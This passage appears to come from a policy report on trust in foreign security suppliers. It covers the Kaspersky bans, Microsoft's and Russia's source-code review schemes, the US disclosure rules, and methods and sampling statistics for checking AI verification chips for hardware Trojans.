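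The absence of incidents is evidence in Kaspersky's favour, because the Russian government had strong reasons to use the software against Germany during the war if it could. But it might save such a tool for a more serious crisis, since it could probably use it on a large scale only once, and a small covert operation might never come to light. In February 2026 the BSI maintained that its reasons had not changed, according to heise online's *Kaspersky*.

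### The American prohibition

In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned the sale of Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products to Americans. The company could not make new agreements from 20 July and had to stop sending updates to existing customers on 29 September. Training, consulting and purely informational services remained legal. The government also placed export controls on Kaspersky businesses, and the Treasury sanctioned twelve of the company's senior executives, according to Nixon Peabody's *Final determination prohibiting Russian Kaspersky software* (2024).

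The Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) followed an investigation of almost three years. The department gave three grounds: Russia has legal power over Kaspersky, the software can collect sensitive data about Americans, and the company could use it to install malware or withhold updates. The published text describes what Russia could do through Kaspersky but cites no case of it doing so. The department declined to weigh how well the products catch viruses, because protecting individual customers well would not remove the danger to the country.

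Kaspersky disputed these grounds in January 2024 and offered measures to reduce the risk. The department answered each point:

| What Kaspersky argued or offered | Why the department rejected it |
|---|---|
| Changes to its American operations and staffing | Employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have access to the systems |
| Staff in Russia see only data that cannot identify a person | Managers can change internal policies at will, engineers can design flaws that bypass them, and the data includes device identifiers and locations |
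| Existing safeguards keep malicious code off users' devices | The company could help attackers without sending any code, by telling them which devices run which software |
| Further technical and operational measures | They would not stop the company from withholding updates or misusing its kernel access |

The point about helping attackers most weakens the case for code review. Kaspersky scans computers all over the world, so it often learns early of unknown flaws in other companies' software, and it knows which customers run that software. It could pass this information to Russian intelligence without putting anything suspicious in its own code. Holding back updates would leave no trace in the code either, because the company would only be failing to send one customer a rule that everyone else received.

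The department's detailed replies are in an appendix that it kept confidential because it contains business information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Kaspersky offered American officials a special review of its code, or how strict its proposed measures were. The department objected that none was "completely effective", a standard that hardly any security measure meets. But its main complaint was that the measures left the link to Russia intact, and stricter versions would have done the same.

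### The comparison of 14 vendors

Kaspersky's best argument is that it discloses more than its competitors. In 2025, *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (TRACS) assessed 14 security vendors against 60 criteria. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce in Austria commissioned the study, and the testing company AV-Comparatives carried it out with the business school MCI and an Italian law firm.

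Kaspersky (2026) reported that it had met or exceeded the industry benchmark in 57 of the 60 categories, more than any other vendor. Only three vendors gave customers access to transparency centres. Kaspersky's offered the most, including the chance to check detection rules and whether builds match public releases. Three vendors supplied a list of the components in their software, four published regular reports on government requests for data, and six let customers inspect virus definitions.

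Because someone else commissioned the study, it is more independent than one Kaspersky had paid for, although the company chose which results to publicise. Kaspersky sent the results to the BSI the day after announcing them. They show that Kaspersky lets its customers check more than most of its rivals do. They have little bearing on the dispute with the BSI, because a vendor can publish every document on the list and still have to obey its government.

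Kaspersky's reports on government requests have the same weakness. In the first half of 2026 the company received 64 requests from authorities in five countries, including Russia, and approved all of them. It classed 63 as requests for technical information that contained no personal data, such as clues for investigating cybercrime. These figures are useful, but they would omit any secret demand from a security service that the law forbade the company to reveal.

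### Trust in the code and trust in the supplier

Suppose a team of German specialists spends a month in Zurich. They read all of the code, rebuild the product, match it to the public release and go through the detection rules, and they find nothing wrong. The next day the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, orders Kaspersky to send one ministry in Berlin a new rule that collects certain documents. The team's findings were correct, but they do not protect the ministry from the new rule. To protect it, the specialists would have to check every update before the ministry installed it, which would make the software slower to recognise new malware.

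The centres might still deter such an order. Kaspersky promises to show visitors all versions of its database updates, so it would have to remove the malicious rule from the archive or risk exposure. Customers who kept copies of their updates could detect the removal by comparing them with the archive in Zurich. This would work better against a rule sent to millions of users than against one sent to a single target, which an intelligence service would probably prefer.

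Reviewers cannot learn from source code how likely such an order is, because that depends on Russian law and the Russian government. Peter Maggs, an expert on Russian law, advised the American government in 2017 that companies such as Kaspersky may have to help the FSB, for example by installing equipment the FSB supplies. Kaspersky published an outside assessment by Kaj Hobér of Uppsala University, which covered three Russian laws on processing and storing data. But when the Commerce Department stated that Kaspersky has to comply with requests from the FSB, the company did not dispute it.

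Critics usually object that Kaspersky cannot refute this reasoning, since every supplier answers to some government and no company can prove that it would disobey its own. The objection is partly fair, as Kaspersky could probably have satisfied the Commerce Department only by cutting its American business off from Russia. But both governments also judged that Russia was hostile and willing to use its legal power over the company, the Americans citing its record of cyberattacks and the Germans its war against Ukraine. Such a judgement can be reasonable without any technical finding, but reviewers cannot confirm or overturn it by inspecting the product.

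The distinction has caused the BSI some legal difficulty, because German law requires it to work from scientific and technical findings. Kaspersky is asking for a stricter law that would limit the BSI's warnings to vulnerabilities that a patch can fix, according to Lobbyregister's *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. Under that law, the BSI could warn the public about a programming error in Kaspersky's software, but not about the company's obligations to the Russian state.

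## American software under foreign review

When American companies let Russia and China inspect their source code, critics in the United States feared that the inspectors might misuse what they learned. With Kaspersky, Western governments feared that the company itself might harm its customers. Microsoft voluntarily offers inspection to dozens of governments, whereas Russia required Western suppliers to allow it as a condition of selling in its market.

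### Microsoft's Government Security Program

Microsoft announced the programme in January 2003 with two signatories: NATO and Atlas, a Russian organisation that signed with the authority of the federal agency for government communications. Atlas's director, Boris Girichev, said that Russian authorities had been less willing to use Microsoft products because they could not see the source code. According to Microsoft (2003), participation was free, and each government could decide whether to disclose that it had joined.

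The company also had a commercial reason. Bekker reported in *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* that many observers saw the programme as an attempt to slow the spread of open-source software. Government users in Germany and France were talking about moving to systems such as Linux, whose code they could read and modify. Microsoft considered more than 60 countries eligible, based on their intellectual property laws and their attitude to intellectual property. It excluded countries under an American trade embargo, such as Cuba and Iraq.

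China joined the same year. Microsoft agreed to let Chinese authorities view the code of Windows XP, then its flagship operating system, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft’s Long Past and Uncertain Future in China* (2021). The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center signed for China. *Microsoft in China*, by the consultancy Horizon Advisory, cites earlier research describing the center as an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service. Microsoft publishes no rule like Kaspersky's against agencies with offensive operations, and it lists national defence agencies as typical participants.

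### What the reviewers can do

A reviewer usually starts with the read-only web portal, which Microsoft calls Code Center Premium. It covers Windows, Office, SharePoint, Exchange and SQL Server, and agencies typically have to use it before they may visit a centre. Microsoft gives looking for vulnerabilities as one use of the portal.

A visit lasts between one day and two weeks. The visitors work on a private network with one rack of servers and eight computers, according to Microsoft's *Transparency Centers*. They get a search engine for source code, Microsoft's diagnostic utilities and IDA, a professional tool that converts a binary into a form that experts can read. They can also bring their own tools if Microsoft approves them.

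Visitors can compile components and compare individual binaries with the ones customers receive, and Microsoft's engineers can walk them through the build process. Most buyers of commercial software get less access than this. But Microsoft describes compiling components, not whole products, so a match covers only the parts the visitors chose. They have eight computers and two weeks, so they have to choose carefully. Microsoft suggests, among other things, the code that generates random numbers. Encryption keys are made from those numbers, so a backdoor that made the numbers predictable would let an eavesdropper guess the keys.

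An agency that sponsors others from its own country is responsible for their compliance with the agreement. Microsoft's *New Beijing Transparency Center announced* (2016) stresses that visitors cannot alter what Microsoft ships to customers. But Microsoft's public descriptions do not explain whether visitors may take notes away, or whether they must report the vulnerabilities they find, as the Banbury staff had to.

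Microsoft's account of the programme also does not include any reviewer's findings. Outsiders cannot tell whether governments found serious flaws and had them repaired, found nothing, or hardly looked, because governments do not have to disclose that they took part.

### Five centres, then four

Until 2014 governments could read the code online and visit Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. Microsoft then opened dedicated centres there and abroad. Microsoft's *The Trend Toward Transparency* gives the first dates below, and Microsoft (2016) gives the date for Brasília.

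| Date | Centre |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | Redmond |
| June 2015 | Brussels |
| September 2016 (announced) | Beijing |
| Early October 2016 | Singapore |
| 19 October 2016 | Brasília |

When the Brussels centre opened, the programme had 42 member agencies from 23 governments, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Opens Transparency Center in Europe*. By September 2016 it had almost 70. Microsoft's *Program Overview* lists five centres and more than 70 agencies, while its *Government Security Program* lists four centres and more than 100 agencies. The latter is probably more recent because it lists more agencies. Microsoft does not name the four centres or explain the difference.

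Beijing is the most likely candidate for the missing centre, but this is a guess. Microsoft has shut at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in China in the past five years, according to The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*, a Reuters report from August 2026. However, in October 2016 Microsoft was already describing a network that covered four regions and mentioning the Chinese centre separately, so it may have gone back to counting that centre separately.

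The new centre worried some Americans from the start. Fortune (2016) raised the possibility that China could steal the technology or use what it learned to improve its spying.

Chinese officials may or may not still be able to read Microsoft's code, but access to it did not win the company their trust. In 2017 Microsoft released Windows 10 China Government Edition after its chief executive personally negotiated with the finance ministry. Several agencies adopted it, but fewer than Microsoft had hoped. Around the same time, the Chinese government introduced guidelines for buying "safe and reliable" services, and Microsoft has said that Beijing considers no foreign operating system compliant. Reuters examined six procurement guides from December 2023 to May 2026. Five did not recommend Microsoft, and the sixth included the government edition subject to extra management requirements.

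China had by then been able to inspect Windows for more than a decade. Beijing also wanted to promote domestic suppliers and had become suspicious after revelations that American firms had helped Washington to spy, so its rejection of Windows does not show that the inspectors found anything. A review can remove a technical objection to a foreign product, but the customer may still reject it for commercial or political reasons.

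### Russia's demand

Russia often required companies to submit to a review and obtain a certificate before they could sell firewalls, antivirus programs or software containing encryption there. The certificate came from either the FSB, the security service, or the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), a defence agency that counters cyber espionage. Reviewers looked for backdoors that American intelligence might have placed in the products. If a company refused a review, the FSB could delay its approval indefinitely or deny it.

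Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) brought the practice to wide attention that June. FSTEC's records showed reviews of 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and of 28 in the following three years. American officials told Reuters that the requests had multiplied after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and relations collapsed. They had warned companies of the risk but had no legal power to stop reviews of ordinary commercial products. The companies also had a commercial interest in Russia, where the technology market was expected to be worth 18.4 billion dollars that year.

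| Company | Response to Russian reviews |
|---|---|
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | Allowed a review of its ArcSight security software in 2016 |
| SAP | Allowed a review of its HANA database for certification in 2016 |
| IBM | Allowed reviews in facilities it controlled |
| Cisco | Allowed regulators to see small parts of its code, which it checked first for exploitable flaws |
| McAfee | Allowed a review in 2015, then stopped government-mandated reviews in 2017 |
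| Symantec | Allowed a review in 2012, then stopped all government reviews in 2016 |
| Trend Micro | Refused a review of its TippingPoint security software |

The agencies usually left source-code review to accredited laboratories, which the Western companies could hire. The most prominent was Echelon, a Moscow firm that tested software for the FSB, FSTEC and the defence ministry. Its president, Alexey Markov, insisted that it was private and independent. The ministry had awarded it medals for protecting state secrets, but Markov called the medals insignificant. Another laboratory, which reviewed IBM's code, had started under the auspices of a defence ministry institute.

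Symantec stopped allowing source-code reviews because of the inspectors. It decided not to use any outside laboratory that had ties to a foreign state or earned most of its money from government-mandated testing, and it said Echelon "didn't meet our bar". Symantec did not think that Russia had tried to hack its products. It gave up most of its business there, which IBM and SAP were evidently unwilling to do.

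The companies that agreed described strict precautions. HPE said the laboratory's staff worked under close supervision at an HPE research centre outside Russia, and that no code left the building. McAfee used its own premises in the United States. SAP held reviews in Germany, according to a person familiar with them, in a room where even pencils were forbidden.

### Software that the Pentagon also used

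ArcSight shows why these precautions did not satisfy the critics. It collects activity records from computers across a network and warns analysts of suspicious patterns, such as a burst of failed logins. The American army, navy and air force all used it, and it helped guard the network the Pentagon uses to exchange classified information. HPE also wanted to sell it to Russia's public sector. Echelon reviewed the code for FSTEC, and HPE said the review found no "backdoor vulnerabilities", according to Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017).

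That was the answer Russia had wanted. But an attacker who knew of an ordinary flaw in ArcSight might be able to stop the software from detecting an intrusion. A contractor to the Russian state had read the source code. The Pentagon agency that runs the military's networks said that HPE had not told it about the review, and that contracts did not require HPE to do so. The agency had not required a source-code review of its own before it bought the product.

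The Pentagon could not easily have switched either. Its logistics agency had written in April 2017 that ArcSight was so embedded that the agency could not consider a competitor without overhauling the existing systems.

Three months later, Reuters' *Tech firms let Russia probe software widely used by US government* (2018) reported that at least seven other agencies used ArcSight, including the State Department's intelligence unit, and that at least eight used reviewed products from SAP, Symantec or McAfee. Symantec replied that the version of its antivirus product Russia saw in 2012 had since received many updates, and that its newest version had never been reviewed. Updates can therefore also protect against a hostile reviewer by removing flaws the reviewer found, but old code can survive many updates, as it did in Huawei's base station software.

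Several companies changed course under this pressure. Micro Focus, the British firm that had bought ArcSight, sharply restricted reviews in late 2017.

### The American duty to disclose

Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had led an effort to remove Kaspersky from government computers, wanted the Pentagon to know about such reviews, as The Washington Times (2018) reported. Congress put her proposal into the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year. Section 1655 bars the Pentagon from acquiring certain products, among them information technology, security software and weapon systems, unless the supplier discloses three things:

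- whether it has let any foreign government review the code of a non-commercial product developed for the Pentagon
- whether it has let a government on a list required by the same act review the source code of any product that the Pentagon uses or intends to use
- whether it holds or has sought an export licence for products containing code custom-developed for a non-commercial product that the Pentagon uses

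The first two also cover an obligation to allow a future review, and they go back to August 2013. The act does not forbid foreign reviews, but if the defence secretary finds that one has created a risk, he must take measures to reduce it, and he can write conditions into the contract.

The Pentagon was slow to apply this law. In November 2018 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018) asked it for clarity because several businesses were already negotiating with foreign parties. The department published a proposed rule on 15 November 2024, more than six years after Congress acted (Crowell & Moring, *Six Years in the Making, DoD Releases Proposed Rule Requiring Disclosure*, 2024). It took comments until January 2025 and, as of October 2026, appears not to have issued a final rule.

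Under the proposal in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024), suppliers would enter their disclosures in a Pentagon database before they could win a contract, keep them current, and require the same of subcontractors. The department estimated that about 12,400 bidders a year would have to do so. It intended to include off-the-shelf products and very small purchases, because exempting them would leave out many of the contracts Congress meant to cover.

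In *DOD Seeks Contractor Disclosures of Foreign Access to Software Source Code*, Wiley, a law firm that represents contractors, judged that the draft required broader disclosures than the act did. Steptoe, another such firm, wrote in *DoD Proposes New Rules Requiring Disclosure of Foreign Access to Software Code* that a company might have to report giving a foreign customer a binary containing code it had first written for the Pentagon.

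The second question could cover Microsoft's programme, because the Pentagon relies heavily on Windows and some participating governments may be on the list. The answer would be of limited use, though, because the Pentagon would learn that Chinese officials had access to the code but not which parts they had read or what they had noticed.

The proposal exempts open-source software, which Russia and China can read in full without permission. The Pentagon can read it too, as can independent researchers who might find a flaw and publish it. A confidential review, by contrast, gives one government an advantage that other customers lack.

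### Trusting a product and learning to attack it

A reviewer who can judge a product's security can also learn how to break it. Suppose an inspector reading ArcSight's code notices that an overlong activity record would overrun a block of memory. She can tell the supplier, who repairs the flaw for everyone, or she can tell her government, which can use it against other customers until the supplier learns of it. The supplier's escort cannot tell which she will do by watching her read the code.

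Banning pencils stops a reviewer from copying out thousands of lines of code, but she can still remember a flaw that takes one sentence to describe. Steve Quane of Trend Micro told Reuters that his researchers could quickly spot exploitable flaws just by reading source code, and he thought it was dangerous to let outsiders look even "for a minute".

Suppliers can lower the risk by showing less code. Cisco exposes only small parts, after searching them for flaws, which gives an inspector less to exploit but also less reason to trust the rest of the product. The search seems more valuable than the limited exposure, because it lets a supplier repair some flaws before anyone else sees them, and all customers benefit from the repairs.

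Rules on reporting are another remedy. Markov told Reuters in 2017 that he had to report any vulnerability to the Russian government, but did so only after alerting the developer and getting its permission. FSTEC confirmed that laboratories inform the developer before they send a report to a government database. It is unclear how Markov could be required to report and also need permission, since a developer could presumably refuse. In 2018 he mentioned informing companies first, but not getting their permission. Even a clear rule would not work against an inspector who conceals what he finds.

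The reviewing state has some reason to report flaws honestly if it uses the product itself. ArcSight's Russian customers included VTB Bank and the state media group Rossiya Segodnya, and a flaw that Moscow kept secret would have left them exposed too. But this incentive is weak when the other side depends on the product far more. Russia could have decided that stopping the American military from detecting cyberattacks was worth a risk to one of its banks.

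### Has it happened?

By early 2018, nobody had publicly traced an attack to a Russian source-code review. Reuters found no such case, and the officials who had warned about the reviews could not name one. HPE dismissed questions about the danger as "hypothetical and speculative". The security expert Alan Paller said that a flaw in ArcSight alone would not have let an attacker into a military network, because the attacker would first have to get past firewalls and other defences.

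EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that companies and security professionals review source code all the time and that asking to do so is not malicious. Markov went further and claimed that the reviews made products much safer, because developers learned of their mistakes and could fix them.

Both are right about code review in general, but Echelon's record also supports the critics. Its directors wrote in 2014 that the firm had found vulnerabilities in half of the foreign and Russian software it reviewed. A laboratory that finds flaws this often would be a valuable source for an intelligence service, whatever its intentions. Schneier pointed out in *HP Shared ArcSight Source Code with Russians* that weaknesses found in ArcSight could be used against any of its customers, not only the Pentagon.

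Horizon Advisory considers it "very likely" that access to Microsoft's code has helped Chinese intelligence carry out intrusions. It notes that American officials have listed more than 340 Microsoft vulnerabilities that hackers have exploited since late 2021, more than for the next five vendors combined. This count is poor evidence about source-code review, because hackers of all kinds target Microsoft's widely used products and Horizon Advisory does not connect any of the flaws to a reviewer.

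The closest thing to a documented case concerns a different Microsoft scheme, the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which gives security companies early details of newly found flaws so they can protect their customers. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft curtailed Chinese companies' access in July 2025 after investigating whether a leak had led to a series of attacks on its SharePoint software. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the think tank FDD, noted that Microsoft had sent participants information about the flaw three times between 24 June and 7 July, the day the attacks began. Microsoft had also suspended a Chinese participant in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement, and it reportedly suspected another after the 2021 mass attacks on its Exchange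 software.

FDD took Microsoft's decision as apparent confirmation that Beijing passes such warnings to its hackers. The timing suggests a leak, but Microsoft has not published proof of one. The comparison with code review is also imperfect, because companies in the scheme were told where a known flaw was, whereas a reviewer has to find one.

The SharePoint attacks also show why a case would be so hard to prove, since they would look much the same however the attackers learned of the flaw. A leaked warning is one explanation. But governments can read SharePoint's source code through Microsoft's portal, and Microsoft had employed engineers in China to maintain the product, as Horizon Advisory recounts from ProPublica's reporting. The attackers could also have found the flaw themselves, as hackers often do.

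The lack of a known case is therefore only mildly reassuring. More than twenty years of Chinese access to Windows source code have produced no public example of a state exploiting a review, which is some evidence because Western companies study Chinese hacking closely. But a state that exploited a review would have every reason to hide it and could do so easily. The fear is well founded because states have the capability and motive, though nobody has shown how much a review adds to what a capable intelligence service can find without one.

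Microsoft's new restriction applies to participating companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". The same test would have excluded Echelon, whose president acknowledged such a duty, from source-code review. It would be harder to apply to Microsoft's Government Security Program, where the reviewers are governments.

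## What a reviewer of a chip would have to check

The Banbury laboratory could rebuild some of Huawei's software and compare the result with the installed program. A government reviewing an AI verification chip would want the same assurance about the chip, but it could not rebuild the chip in a reading room. Several companies usually help design and make a chip, and any of them could add something hidden. The reviewer therefore has to check the result of each step and find evidence that the next step followed it.

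### From specification to silicon

Work on a chip starts with a specification, which describes what the chip should do. An AI verification chip might have to count the hours a processor runs and sign the total with a secret key. Engineers then write design code, which describes the chip's logic much as source code describes a program. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article on chip supply chains from a company that builds cryptocurrency infrastructure, gives an example that contains this line:

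```
assign F = ~((A & B) | (C & D));
```

The signal F is off if A and B are both on, or if C and D are both on. Otherwise F is on.

Software turns the design code into a circuit description, which lists small logic units called cells and the connections between them. The factory supplies the library of cells, which typically has a few hundred types. More software arranges the cells and wires to produce the layout, a drawing of every layer of the chip. From the layout the factory makes masks, the plates it uses to print each layer on silicon with light. The finished piece of silicon is the die. As many as ten parties may handle it during packaging, testing and delivery.

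| Stage | What a reviewer could inspect | What could change afterwards | Evidence linking it to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The promised functions and limits | Engineers could add functions it does not mention | Reviewers' reading of the design code, and proofs of particular properties |
| Design code | The chip's logic | Staff or design software could alter the circuit | Formal comparison with the circuit description |
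| Circuit description | The cells and their connections | Someone could add or swap cells while preparing the layout | Comparison with the circuit that the layout would form |
| Layout | The shapes in every layer | Someone could change the file on its way to the factory | Comparison with the mask patterns, if the factory allows it |
| Masks | The patterns on the plates | The factory could use other plates or change the process | Images of finished chips |
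| Die | Sampled chips, which the closest inspection destroys | Someone could substitute or tamper with other chips | Random selection after delivery, and seals |
| Firmware | Source code and builds | The maker could issue an update | Signed reports of what the chip is running |
| Secret keys | The circuits that create and store them | Someone could copy a key | None that a reviewer can see on the chip |

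The designer usually owns most of the design code and can show it to visitors, but it often licenses some parts, such as the circuits that control memory, from companies that do not allow publication. The layout is harder to show because factories treat the files describing their manufacturing processes as trade secrets, and their confidentiality agreements also cover any layout made with those files. British officials had a similar problem with Huawei, whose suppliers had not agreed to show their code to outsiders.

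Some factories have published the files for old processes. Manufacturers name each generation of process by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser circuits. When Flashbots wrote, the most advanced published process was 130 nanometres, while the best factories had reached about 2 nanometres. A chip made at 130 nanometres can cost 20 times as much as the same chip made at 28, and be five to ten times worse in speed and power use. This may rule out old processes for an AI verification chip. Petrie and Aarne think it would be useful if the chip could repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell processor.

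### Comparing the stages of the design

Formal comparison is the strongest check available before manufacture. The software that converts design code can use any cells that give the right result. It might build F from one cell that combines A and B, another that combines C and D, and a third that joins their outputs. The circuit description then looks nothing like the line of design code, so a reviewer cannot check one against the other by reading them.

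The reviewer can compare how the code and the circuit behave. Four signals, each on or off, have 16 combinations, and a person could check by hand that the two agree on all of them. With 64 signals there are about 18 quintillion combinations, so comparison software proves mathematically that the code and the circuit always agree. Ordinary tests are weaker because they cover only the cases that somebody thought to try.

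Other software compares the layout with the circuit description. It works out which circuit the drawn shapes would form and checks that circuit against the list of cells and connections. The reviewer needs the factory's secret files for this, because they define what each shape means.

Like binary equivalence checks for software, both comparisons show only that one version matches another. Reviewers have to read the design code to find a backdoor in it. They can also try to prove specific claims, for example that the secret key can never reach an output. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, such proofs take a lot of labour and are hard to apply to complex designs. This favours reviewing a small, separate verification module rather than the whole AI processor.

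A small security module may not be connected to the rest of the chip in the way reviewers assume. A supplier could publish an excellent module and include it in the chip, but have other circuits perform the module's functions. Reviewers would therefore have to trace the module's connections into the processor, where the supplier has more secrets to protect.

### Why nobody can rebuild a chip and compare it

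The nearest equivalent to rebuilding a program is to run the design software again and check whether it produces the same layout. It may not, because the software saves time with methods that can give a different result on each run. Rerunning it also takes a lot of computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a figure from Amazon's cloud business of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on a single modern design.

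Even an identical layout would only show where the layout came from, not whether the chip matched it. To check the chip by rebuilding it, the reviewer would need masks and a factory that both sides trusted. The rebuilt chip would still differ slightly from the original, because no factory can make two chips exactly alike. A reviewer comparing two binaries can ask for an explanation of every differing byte, but a reviewer comparing two chips would have to decide which physical differences to ignore.

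A reviewer also cannot copy a chip's circuits out of it, as one can copy a program from a device. To see the finest details, the reviewer generally has to take the chip apart, which makes it unusable, so nobody will have examined the chips in the data centre as closely.

### Testing a chip without damaging it

Electrical testing is the cheapest check. Testers send signals into the chip and compare the outputs with those the design should produce. They can also measure its power use or response time. These tests are good at finding manufacturing faults and malicious changes that are always active, but bad at finding a change that stays dormant until a rare trigger, as the two lines added to Linux did.

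Infrared light passes through silicon but not through metal, so an infrared camera can photograph the inside of a chip from the back. The picture shows which areas are empty and which contain circuits, and can reveal a large added circuit, but it does not show the wiring. The back of the chip must also be exposed, and several coverings that make tampering visible would block the view. A designer may therefore have to choose between easy inspection and protection against tampering by the chip's owner.

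X-rays give much sharper pictures. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nanometres in a commercial chip. That should be fine enough even for the newest chips, because the finest wires in the 2-nanometre generation, despite its name, repeat about every 20 nanometres. But the sample was less than five thousandths of a millimetre across and had been cut out of the chip. In earlier work, the researchers imaged a 16-nanometre chip without cutting out a sample, at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres.

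Both experiments used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a building. So did *BeST* (2026), in which researchers thinned a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller from the back and imaged part of it. Few laboratories have one. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) gives the resolution of commercial X-ray tools for ordinary laboratories as 300 nanometres to one micrometre, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. For the finest detail, chipmakers use electron microscopes, which destroy the part they examine.

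### Taking chips apart

The best public test of destructive inspection is reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented at a security conference in May 2023. They tested how well an inspector could find hardware Trojans, which are malicious alterations to a chip. They used four chips that Thorben Moos had designed during his doctoral research, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations.

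The chips already existed, so the team could not alter them. As Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, Moos changed the design files instead, so that each chip differed from its file as if a factory had tampered with it. He made ten changes per chip. In four places the chip had a working cell that the file did not show, and in six it had a different cell from the one in the file. His colleagues had to find the changes without knowing where they were or what to look for.

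They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layer, which contains the cells. Then they took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope, joined them and lined them up with the design file. Software compared every cell with its label.

| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
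| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, which is impressive because the changes made up only about 0.001 per cent of the cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The team expected better microscopes, a clean room and better software to raise the detection rate.

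The result is less reassuring for an AI verification chip. The team photographed only the layer with the cells, so they would not have seen a change to the wiring above it. They also needed 36 hours to cover slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would need about five months for 100 square millimetres. Inspectors could divide the work among many microscopes or examine only the security module. They could also check every layer by grinding a separate copy of the chip down to each one, but that destroys more chips.

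In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures. They compared the positions of the tiny vertical contacts in each cell, which appear as bright dots, and averaged 50 examples of each type of cell to remove the effects of dust and blur. Their method found all 40 changes, including the three that the earlier team had missed, though it gave more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip.

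But they also found pairs of cells in all four libraries that do different jobs and look almost or exactly the same from the back. The 28-nanometre library was the worst, with five pairs that their method could not tell apart. A sharper picture of the contacts would not help, because they are in the same places in both cells. The original test did not reveal this because it included only six replaced cells per chip, and nobody had chosen them to resemble the originals.

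Dorschel and colleagues propose keeping the look-alike cells out of the design. For a 28-nanometre processor design, this meant excluding nine types of cell and increased the chip's area by only 0.013 per cent. This approach suits a verification chip because two states could agree on the permitted cells before anyone designs it. It does not protect against every change a factory could make. For example, changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon may not appear in ordinary pictures, and imaging a whole chip with methods that reveal them would be costly.

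Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to be more common in newer generations, but they had no pictures to test this. As of October 2026, there seems to be no comparable public test on a process newer than 28 nanometres. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes another contest between attackers and defenders, in which four teams of chip designers repaired weaknesses in layouts while three specialists tried to exploit them. That contest tested ways to protect a layout before manufacture, so its results don't show how reliably inspectors can find altered chips afterwards.

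### How many chips to destroy

An inspector who destroys some chips to learn about the rest has to decide how many are enough. Suppose that someone has altered a share p of the chips in a large shipment, and that the inspector picks n chips at random and has a perfect test. Each chip is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore:

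```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If one chip in 100 is altered, the inspector needs to check 299 chips for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If one in 1,000 is altered, the inspector needs to check 2,995. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the shipment, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

A real test misses some altered chips. If it detects an altered chip with probability d, each chip the inspector picks has probability p × d of being altered and caught, so p × d replaces p in the formula. Puschner and colleagues found half of the replaced cells at 28 nanometres, so d might be 0.5 for a chip with one replaced cell.

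| Share of chips altered | Chips needed with a perfect test | Chips needed if the test finds half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The figure of one half rests on only six cells, and three finds in six tries are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. Across that range, with one altered chip in 100, the inspector would need between about 340 chips and more than 2,500. At 360 false alarms per chip, a sample of 299 chips would also give more than 100,000 cells to check again, although the inspector could dismiss some of them together if they recurred in every chip.

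The formula also assumes that the test has an independent chance of detecting each altered chip. That is reasonable when misses come from dust or blurred pictures, because the next chip will have its dust somewhere else. It is wrong if the replacement cell looks the same as the original, because the test will then miss it every time. In that case d is zero, and the inspector could destroy the whole shipment in testing and find nothing. Excluding look-alike cells from the design is therefore more useful than testing a larger sample.

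The smallest share of altered chips that matters depends on what the inspector fears. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, one per cent is 1,000 chips, and a state that altered fewer would gain little computing power. Sampling works well against this danger. But a spy might need only one altered chip in the right data centre, and a sample of 299 chips from the same fleet would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Flashbots suggests assigning chips to buyers at random, so that a manufacturer cannot direct an altered chip to a chosen victim.

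A change to the layout or the masks will normally appear in every chip made from them, because the masks print the same pattern each time. The inspector can then examine any chip, but needs something reliable to compare it with, since comparing the chips with one another would not reveal the change. Comparing a chip with the layout would expose a change that the factory made after receiving the file. If the designer had put the change in the layout, images of the chip would match it, and the inspector would have to check the layout against the design code. If the change was already in the design code, every comparison would succeed, and only a careful reader of the code could find it.

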